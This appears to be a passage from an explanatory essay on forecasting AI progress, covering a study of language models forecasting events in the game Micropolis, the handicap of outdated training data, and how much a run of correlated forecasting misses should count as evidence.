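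Lee and colleagues have more direct evidence that subject knowledge matters. They gave 24 models 206 true-or-false statements about the inner workings of the city simulation game Micropolis and let them answer "unknown". Models that scored higher made better forecasts about events in the game that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. The correlation was 0.81, or 0.59 after accounting for general capability. For rare events, it was only 0.12 after the same adjustment. The study can't show that the knowledge caused the better forecasts, but it fits the idea that forecasting ability depends partly on the subject.

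AI systems have an extra handicap when they forecast AI, because their training data describes older and weaker models and news searches may only partly make up for this. Being a few months out of date matters more for AI than for slower-changing subjects such as election rules.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records of forecasting AI capabilities did much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier forecast of the coming years of AI. Its technical predictions held up, but most of its political ones didn't.

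### How much a few misses prove

Some of the experts Alexander interviewed don't think there is a problem with forecasts about AI. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. If the forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember that forecast.

The misses in Todd's table are also closely related. If AI improves faster than expected in one year, mathematics and programming scores will probably both beat the forecasts, and company revenues may too. Five such questions with an average correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. Todd's count of formal forecasts is less one-sided than the table, with three inside the ranges Todd had given and two much too low.

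This defence weakens if the errors continue in the same direction. A well-calibrated forecaster should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. If each year were a coin toss, five underestimates in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. But Alexander doesn't list the years, and the 2025 survey shows that at least one large group did not consistently underestimate progress.

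The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that the best general forecasters have been slower than AI specialists to expect AI progress, but even that depends on who counts as a good forecaster. According to the 2023 post, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, expected much more change from AI than the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of existential risk did. Both groups had good records on ordinary questions, so those records couldn't show which group to believe about AI.
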